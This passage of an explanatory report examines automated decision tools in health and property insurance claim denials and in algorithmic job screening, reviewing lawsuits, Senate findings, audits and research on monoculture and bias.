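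Errors in the other two uses fall on the customer. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a test gets a bill, which she can contest. But American health insurers also require prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for many treatments. A patient wrongly denied at that stage may go without treatment, and winning an appeal months later won't give it to her when she needed it. The same is true if an insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing facility because software predicted that she would have recovered by then.

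Insurers also save far more from denials than from quick approvals. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes internal estimates from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. In 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.

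In 2019, CVS tested a model that could only approve requests, using two thresholds. The looser one approved more requests but lost about $400,000, while the stricter one saved $3.6 million. CVS counted a mistake whenever the model approved a request that its staff thought they should deny. Because CVS treated the staff's denials as correct, the test could not show how many were wrong. CVS did not use the model until 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation.

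### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, and of the illnesses for which it will pay for each one. When a bill arrives, the software checks the procedure and diagnosis against this list. If they don't match, it marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary.

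Many states require a doctor to review such denials. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors signed off on them in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took about ten seconds to sign off on 50. The documents show that doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

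PxDx made it profitable to deny small claims. A denial reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 it was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file. Cigna estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per denial.

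Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and never denies care, because patients have already had the treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said it identifies claims Cigna has a right to refuse. Some of the denials were surely correct, and paying every claim without reading it is not a careful way to spend premiums either.

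But a mismatch between two codes is weak evidence that a patient didn't need a test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, it replied that his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of the denials would stand, including any that were wrong.

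### From predicted stay to target

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which it bought in 2020. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the company's statement in the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the tool takes into account the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities.

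The Senate report describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. naviHealth projected a stay of 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer says naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

An estimate like this can be accurate on average but wrong for many individuals. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 28 days. The average is 16.6. If the insurer pays for at most 17 days, four of the ten lose coverage too early and miss a total of 24 days of care.

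Whether this happens depends on what staff do with the estimate. *Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) cites a report by the health news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room for clinical judgement, but if they applied it to an employee's average, long stays could be balanced against short ones. The lawsuit also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections.

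If these claims are true, the target would also have made errors harder to find. Many patients leave when their coverage ends, so actual stays would move closer to the projected ones and make the tool look more accurate than it was. This is similar to the bank whose high interest rates caused the defaults it had predicted.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. It says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria.

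### Denial rates before and after

The Senate subcommittee obtained figures from three insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The insurers denied the following shares of requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
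| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied about 34,000 of these requests in 2022. At its 2019 denial rate, it would have denied about 3,800. Its denial rate for all types of post-hospital care facility rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, but its overall denial rate, which includes every kind of treatment, rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators collected only the overall rate, so they could not see the larger increase for post-hospital care.

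The denial rates do not establish that nH Predict was to blame, although 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share than either throughout. The figures also cover requests to enter a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about stays that UnitedHealth allegedly cut short. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions.

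The report has more direct evidence about a different UnitedHealthcare tool, an "auto authorization model" that sorted requests into those it could approve and those that needed human review. Early tests in 2021 led to faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, or the tool may have drawn reviewers' attention to reasons to deny and away from reasons to approve. UnitedHealthcare could have checked by asking other clinicians to decide a sample of the same cases independently.

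Denial rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, compared with 5.8% for Humana and 4.2% for Elevance. But UnitedHealth received about 1.0 request per member, compared with 2.2 for Humana and 3.0 for Elevance, so all three denied about 13 requests per 100 members. If an insurer stops requiring approval for routine treatments, its denial rate will rise even if it denies no more requests than before.

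### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing facility after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice, and that his family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

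Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, joined later. Her doctor had prescribed a month of therapy after a blood disorder nearly killed her, but the lawsuit says UnitedHealth ended her coverage after ten days and rejected her appeal. She could not afford to stay, so she went home, fell three days later and soon afterwards needed emergency treatment for a severe brain bleed. Nobody can be sure a longer stay would have prevented the fall, but if the denial was wrong, refunding her costs would be only a small part of putting it right.

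In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would decide insurance claims. The court could therefore find that UnitedHealth broke its contracts without deciding whether nH Predict's estimates were any good.

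On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. They include the company's analyses of nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the performance reviews and pay of staff who handled these claims. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 members of the proposed class. According to Becker's, it does not have to disclose the tool's source code.

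UnitedHealth had objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it says nH Predict came into use. The judge disagreed, partly because the Senate report had found that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the Senate figures start in 2019 and contain almost nothing from before the tool, so the older records could provide the missing baseline. The staff reviews may be even more useful, because they could show whether managers punished staff for departing from the estimates. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations are true.

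### Is the error rate 90%?

The lawsuit's most widely repeated claim is that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate". Healthcare Dive explains that this is a reversal rate. According to the lawsuit, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. Healthcare Dive also cites a KFF analysis in which patients appealed only 0.2% of denials. If both figures apply, about 0.18% of all denials were overturned and 0.02% were upheld. The other 99.8% were never appealed, so it is unknown how many of them were wrong.

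The 0.2% is probably too low for this case. PBS gives the same share for more than 49 million denials in 2021, but those probably came from plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, not Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Appeals therefore overturned about 9.3% of all denials and left 2.2% in place, while the remaining 88.5% were never appealed.

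Even the 9.3% needs careful interpretation. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor sent a document missing from the original request. The original denial may then have been reasonable given what the insurer had, although the patient still had to wait.

A better estimate comes from federal inspectors who examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. According to the Senate report, they found that insurers should have approved 13% of these requests. That year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed just over 80% of those, or about 6% of all denials. If the 13% and 6% figures are roughly right, appeals corrected no more than about half of the wrongful denials.

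The 13% is an average for Medicare Advantage, so nH Predict's own error rate could be much higher or lower. But it shows how misleading a reversal rate can be. ProPublica quotes a letter to Cigna in which members of Congress suggested that if the company's reversal rate resembled the roughly 80% in Medicare Advantage, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. That may well be true, but the reversal rate doesn't show how many patients were affected.

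### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 its administrator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot in six states called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). Six technology companies use AI to help check requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A licensed clinician must make the final decision.

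The companies receive a percentage of the savings. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that CMS doesn't think this encourages them to deny requests, because CMS will monitor denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it. These safeguards work only if CMS can recognise wrongful denials, including those that nobody appeals.

In early figures from Texas, the company initially approved about 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after doctors reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The doctors approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first check. This is encouraging evidence that the human reviewers were doing real work, but it also suggests that the first check was far too strict or that many requests arrived incomplete.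 The final rate of 84% is not unusually low, since other kinds of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare had an approval rate of about 77% in 2024.

The first independent study, by Neprash and Barnett, used more than 310 million patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR services by 19.5%. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether patients missed wasteful or necessary treatment.

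Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped submitting requests. If so, denial and appeal rates won't show the pilot's full effect, because they cover only the requests doctors submitted. To find out whether patients lost care they needed, researchers would have to follow their health, for example by checking whether more of them later needed surgery or stronger painkillers.

CMS noticed practical problems quickly. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems such as late responses and technical failures. The records behind this account come from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that criticises the pilot. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization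 Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records also contain reports of harm to patients. These reports are a good reason to investigate, though they don't show how common the harm is.

### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Several states have responded by restricting automated denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use software but requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history, not just data about groups. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually since July 2026.

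The effect of these laws depends on their wording. Cigna's doctors had already signed every PxDx denial, so a law that merely required a doctor's decision might have changed little. A duty to review each case individually is harder to meet at 1.2 seconds per case. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's existing law.

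State laws also fail to cover many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which is why the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims. Federal law also largely exempts employers from state regulation if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims.

CMS said in February 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers may use AI to help predict a patient's length of stay but must base coverage decisions on the individual's circumstances. The Senate report objects that CMS did not explain how to stop the prediction from influencing the decision. That would be hard if reviewers see the prediction first. Insurers could instead ask reviewers to record their own judgement before showing them the prediction.

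### Car and home claims

Car and home insurers have been quicker to start paying claims without human involvement, since many claims are small and customers can photograph the damage. The American insurer Lemonade says that in 2016 its software checked a claim for a stolen coat, ran 18 fraud tests and sent the payment in three seconds. The British insurer Aviva introduced more than 80 models in its motor claims business. The consultancy McKinsey says they cut the time to establish who was at fault in complex cases by 23 days, and that complaints fell by 65%. These are the industry's own figures, but the gains are plausible and matter to someone waiting for a car.

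The same software can delay other customers' claims if it wrongly flags them as possible fraud. In a lawsuit filed in 2022, Black homeowners alleged that State Farm's fraud-detection software subjected them to more checks and longer delays than white homeowners. They relied partly on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black homeowners were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. The survey couldn't show that software caused the difference. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in 2023.

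Software can also approve a claim but pay too little. When a car is beyond repair, the insurer pays what the car was worth, which software estimates from the asking prices of similar cars. Owners have sued the insurer Progressive because its software lowered those prices on the assumption that buyers haggle. The owners say this is often untrue now that many dealers have fixed prices. If the software wrongly takes 4% off the value of a $15,000 car, the owner loses $600. She receives a payment and a detailed valuation, so she may never suspect a mistake.

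Progressive says the adjustment reflects what buyers actually pay. In 2025, several federal appeals courts refused to let owners sue as a group, because each owner would have to show that their own car was worth more than Progressive had paid. Few owners will hire a lawyer and a valuer on their own to recover $600.

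## What happens when software screens job applicants, often for many employers at once?

A rejected job applicant usually gets a standard email or no reply at all, and can't tell whether a recruiter preferred someone else or never opened her application. Few employers offer an appeal, whereas a patient whose insurer denies a claim at least gets a bill she can contest.

### From application to shortlist

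Large employers narrow down applications in stages. Applicants first answer questions on an online form, such as whether they have a required licence, and software rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. Software then scores and ranks the remaining applicants, either by comparing their CVs with the job description or by assessing their performance in tests, games or recorded interviews. A recruiter reads down the ranking until she has enough people for a manager to interview, and the manager chooses one.

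Suppose 2,400 people apply for one job. The opening questions remove 400, and software ranks the other 2,000. Reading all 2,000 at five minutes each would take a recruiter about a month. She reads the top 100 instead, which takes about eight hours, and leaves the other 1,900 unopened.

Recruiters look further down the ranking when there are fewer applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research on such cases, in which applicants from the bottom half of the ranking made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

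Most American employers seem to use screening software, but the exact share is unclear. Bommasani and colleagues put it at over 90%, while Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, put it at three-quarters, though both cite the same 2021 report. Many employers also buy from the same few vendors. In 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used products from one vendor, HireVue.

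Like a lender, an employer rarely learns that it turned away a good applicant, so a vendor's mistake can go unnoticed at every company that buys the software.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

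A screening model trained on an employer's current staff learns to identify applicants who resemble them. If the employer has never hired a certain kind of good worker, the model has no examples of one.

The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not block publication. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

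The researchers assume that everyone else was rejected. They had no data on whom employers interviewed or hired, and clients used the scores in different ways. But the assumption is fair for most positions, which received 2,404 applications on average. The recommended group would usually have contained about 1,400 people, so a recruiter had little reason to look beyond it.

### Fair on average, unfair for particular jobs

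American regulators check for hiring discrimination with the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, which would not prompt an investigation. The company's own researchers had earlier reached a similar result.

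However, the official guidelines apply to each job separately, and an average over many jobs can hide large differences. The table shows how, with invented numbers for two jobs that each have 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse job | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) | 0.83 |
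| Analyst job | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 (55%) | 1,020 (51%) | 0.93 |

The figures for the analyst job fail the test, but the combined figures pass comfortably. A Black applicant who wants to be an analyst gains nothing if the warehouse model favours Black applicants.

When Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62%. This count is corrected for the false alarms expected when testing hundreds of positions, and would have been 136 without the correction. The 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed.

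Asian applicants faced adverse impact in a smaller share of positions (47 of 883), but many more of them applied, so the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications.

These results are surprising because the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The most likely explanation is that job applicants differ from the people developers test the model on, so a vendor also needs to check the results after launch.

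The vendor needs only its own decisions and each applicant's race for this, like a lender checking for disparate impact. But about 60% of applicants in the data had no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask about it.

Adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a test that predicts good work unless a less discriminatory test would work equally well. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the games predicted job performance. If the games didn't, thousands of people lost a chance at a job for no benefit to anyone.

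### Rejected from every job

The researchers also examined what happened to people who applied for several jobs through pymetrics. Some would be rejected every time by chance alone, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if the decisions were independent, and used that as a baseline. For example, if three jobs have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, the chance of being rejected from all three would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

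For every number of applications, the share of people turned down for all the positions they applied to was higher than it would have been if each job had independently rejected half of its applicants. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were turned down for all of them, compared with an expected share of about 6%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were, compared with about 0.1%.

The 4% is about 21 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The broader pattern is much better established, because more than 500,000 people applied to at least two.

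One reason for the pattern is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could therefore be judged on those results in every application for most of a year. In a few cases the overlap was complete because different employers used an identical model. The researchers found 42 such models.

Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters to check whether ordinary hiring has the same problem. Between 2019 and 2021, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which applications got a callback. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as if one person had sent them. The share of these fictitious applicants whom every company ignored was very close to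 the share expected if the companies had decided independently.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore come from centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters working independently would all tend to reject the weakest ones. Some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

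### Would more applications have helped?

Software let the researchers test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their game results through 495 models, which worked for 939 applicants. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models, about 11% of the total.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test, since people don't apply for 495 jobs. For each person, they considered only the models that shared at least one applicant with the models she had really faced, an average of 145 per person, and drew a random selection from these. The share of people rejected by every model selected for them fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

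Applying more widely helps, but less than an applicant might expect, and passing this stage only gets her application in front of a recruiter. The problem affected a small share of applicants, because 84% used pymetrics only once in four years. A vendor with a much larger share of the market could affect far more people.

### Why rational employers may choose the same software

Algorithmic monoculture, where many employers use the same software, can also harm the employers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that each employer can have a good reason to adopt the same, more accurate software, yet all can end up with worse staff.

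Suppose one applicant is excellent and the rest are ordinary. Two employers hire one person each, and chance decides which of them chooses first. Each employer's own recruiters recognise the excellent applicant 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A vendor sells software that recognises her 90% of the time, but if it misses her, it misses her for both employers. The table gives each employer's chance of hiring her:

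| | B uses its own recruiters | B uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own recruiters | A 48%, B 48% | A 44%, B 54% |
| A uses the software | A 54%, B 44% | A 45%, B 45% |

If both rely on their own recruiters, both overlook her 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. One of them hires her the other 96% of the time, so each has a 48% chance of hiring her. If only A buys the software, A has a 90% chance of hiring her when it chooses first. When it chooses second, it hires her only if B's recruiters miss her and the software doesn't, a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance. A's overall chance is the average of the two, 54%.

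Employers A and B each do better with the software whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, instead of the 48% they would have had if neither had bought it. Her chance of getting a job also falls, from 96% to 90%.

The example depends on the two sets of recruiters making different mistakes. If both dislike the same foreign accent, they will often overlook the same applicant. When the chance that both overlook her is above 10%, the shared software is more likely to find her than they are.

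In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model. When employers choose their own methods, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. This holds if, roughly speaking, each method is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. In the example, the best arrangement is for only one employer to buy the software, which gives a 98% chance that somebody hires the excellent applicant. The actual 90% is well above half of that. The limit is reassuring for employers, but it concerns only the value of the people they hire, not the harm to those they wrongly reject.

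Sharing a ranking can also waste interviews. If two employers interview the same candidate, who has a 90% chance of passing both interviews and otherwise fails both, each has only a 45% chance of hiring her. Either would do better to interview someone with a 60% chance of passing whom the other has ignored. In the model of Baek and colleagues, employers that allow for their rivals' choices fill many more jobs than employers that all interview the top scorers. Ten such employers could fill nearly ten times as many if each can interview only a tiny share of applicants. But an employer would need to know whom its rivals are interviewing. Working this out from its own records could take hundreds of past cases, though the vendor has the information and could share it.

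### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers could avoid monoculture by using different software, as long as the products make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to agree on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

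They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and they rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. They counted the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rated a pair too generously, every model that rated it correctly would seem to make the same mistake.

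Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers each chose a quarter at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get none. With a variety of models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but the result is still far from that of 20 independent choices. Some of that 20% may have had CVs that suited none of the jobs.

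The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, which on this evidence could make their errors more alike, but that would need to be tested.

### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

The number of applicants who get no interviews is a poor guide to the number who end up without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. An employer whose first choice takes another job will hire the next person on the list. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that raised concerns about monoculture, so he is familiar with the case against it.

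Kim and colleagues found something similar when they extended their simulation so that 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants. Employers did worst when they all used the same model. But successful applicants were then more likely to get a job they liked, because candidates the model ranked highly had many offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which could help people who have little time to apply. When employers chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all employers used the same model.

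Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm could outperform many separate ones if it combined the information they use. In their simulations, averaging all the employers' estimates of each candidate produced the best hires. They admit that this may be impractical, since it could require collecting the opinions of all the recruiters the software was supposed to replace. They give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm may never try out unfamiliar kinds of candidates.

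Hedden and Raghavan's argument about the number of jobs is convincing, and it would be a mistake to blame shared software for general unemployment. But it also matters who the ten people without jobs are, and whether the same people are left out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to recent work or new qualifications. The pymetrics system reused game results for 330 days, and during that time it did not meet that standard. A capable person with an unlucky result would have had to wait or find employers that used a different system.

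Shared software can also create unfairness that no single employer would notice. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) studies what happens when different colleges' rankings agree more closely about one group of applicants than about another. The same reasoning applies to employers. Suppose two employers each approve half of group X and half of group Y. Their opinions of people in group X are independent, so 75% of that group get at least one approval. But they always agree about people in group Y, perhaps because both judge them only by the same test, so only 50% of that group get at least one.

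Each employer has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, but the ratio across both is 50 divided by 75, or 0.67. Castera and colleagues find that closer agreement among employers generally helps more people get their first choice, but that the group employers agree about most is more likely to end up with nothing, which an audit of one employer at a time can't detect.

### Language models as screeners and interviewers

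Tests of whether language models treat CVs fairly give mixed results, like the tests on loan applications. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models tended to score women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower. This changed the chance of being hired by only one to three percentage points, which would be hard to notice in one company's records but could affect many people across a labour market. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran's tests found no significant gaps in hiring.

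*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favour CVs written by the same model, a bias that an employer would miss if it checked only for racial and gender bias. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants whose CVs were written by the screening model were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

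The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel describe an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after a month than those by human recruiters. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI.

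This large experiment with real jobs measured what happened after people were hired, which few studies of hiring do. But human recruiters made the decision in both groups, after reviewing the interview. The experiment therefore supports using software to gather better information about applicants, but doesn't show that software should reject people whom no recruiter has considered.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

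A lawsuit in California may decide whether a vendor is responsible when its software screens out applicants for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to HR Dive (2026), he alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools. Other applicants have joined him, and they allege that the tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

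Discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday wasn't the employer in these cases. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruits candidates. But it let the case proceed because Workday could be an "agent" of its customers if they had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing applicants to its software. Workday's liability may therefore depend on how much its customers leave to the software.

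In 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other affected applicants can join. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in March 2026. She also dismissed some claims but let the applicants rewrite them.

On 22 June 2026, the judge allowed most of the rewritten claims to go ahead, CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports. One claim is that the software screens people out based on signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment. Another relies on California's discrimination law, even though many of the applicants live elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she accepted this because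 the applicants say the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The company calls the claims false. It says its tools consider only job qualifications and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Even with that control, recruiters may never open low-ranked applications.

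Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The lawsuit could show whether the company tests each job separately. As of April 2026, the two sides were in discovery, when they must share evidence.

Cases like this are rare, partly because many applicants don't know that software screened them. In another California lawsuit, applicants allege that the company Eightfold compiled reports on them from outside sources without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". If that is true, they had no chance to correct mistakes in the reports.

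### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make such problems visible with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by race and sex, and tell applicants about the tools.

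Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An employer that decides its tool doesn't qualify need not publish anything, so an outsider can't distinguish it from one that ignores the law.

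The city has not done much to find out either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When it reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

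Even audits that fully comply with the city's rules could miss adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city lets vendors combine data from several employers for an audit, and that its official example appears to merge all the positions. Merging the positions in the pymetrics data gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.90 and hides the 82 positions with adverse impact. The researchers want auditors to test each position separately.

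That would work well for jobs with thousands of applicants but less well for those with few. If 28 of 40 white applicants pass and only 20 of 40 Black applicants do, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.71, but that gap could be due to chance. Auditors could combine several years of data for the same job, but those years would be harder to compare if the vendor kept updating its model.

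## How often does automated content moderation get it wrong?

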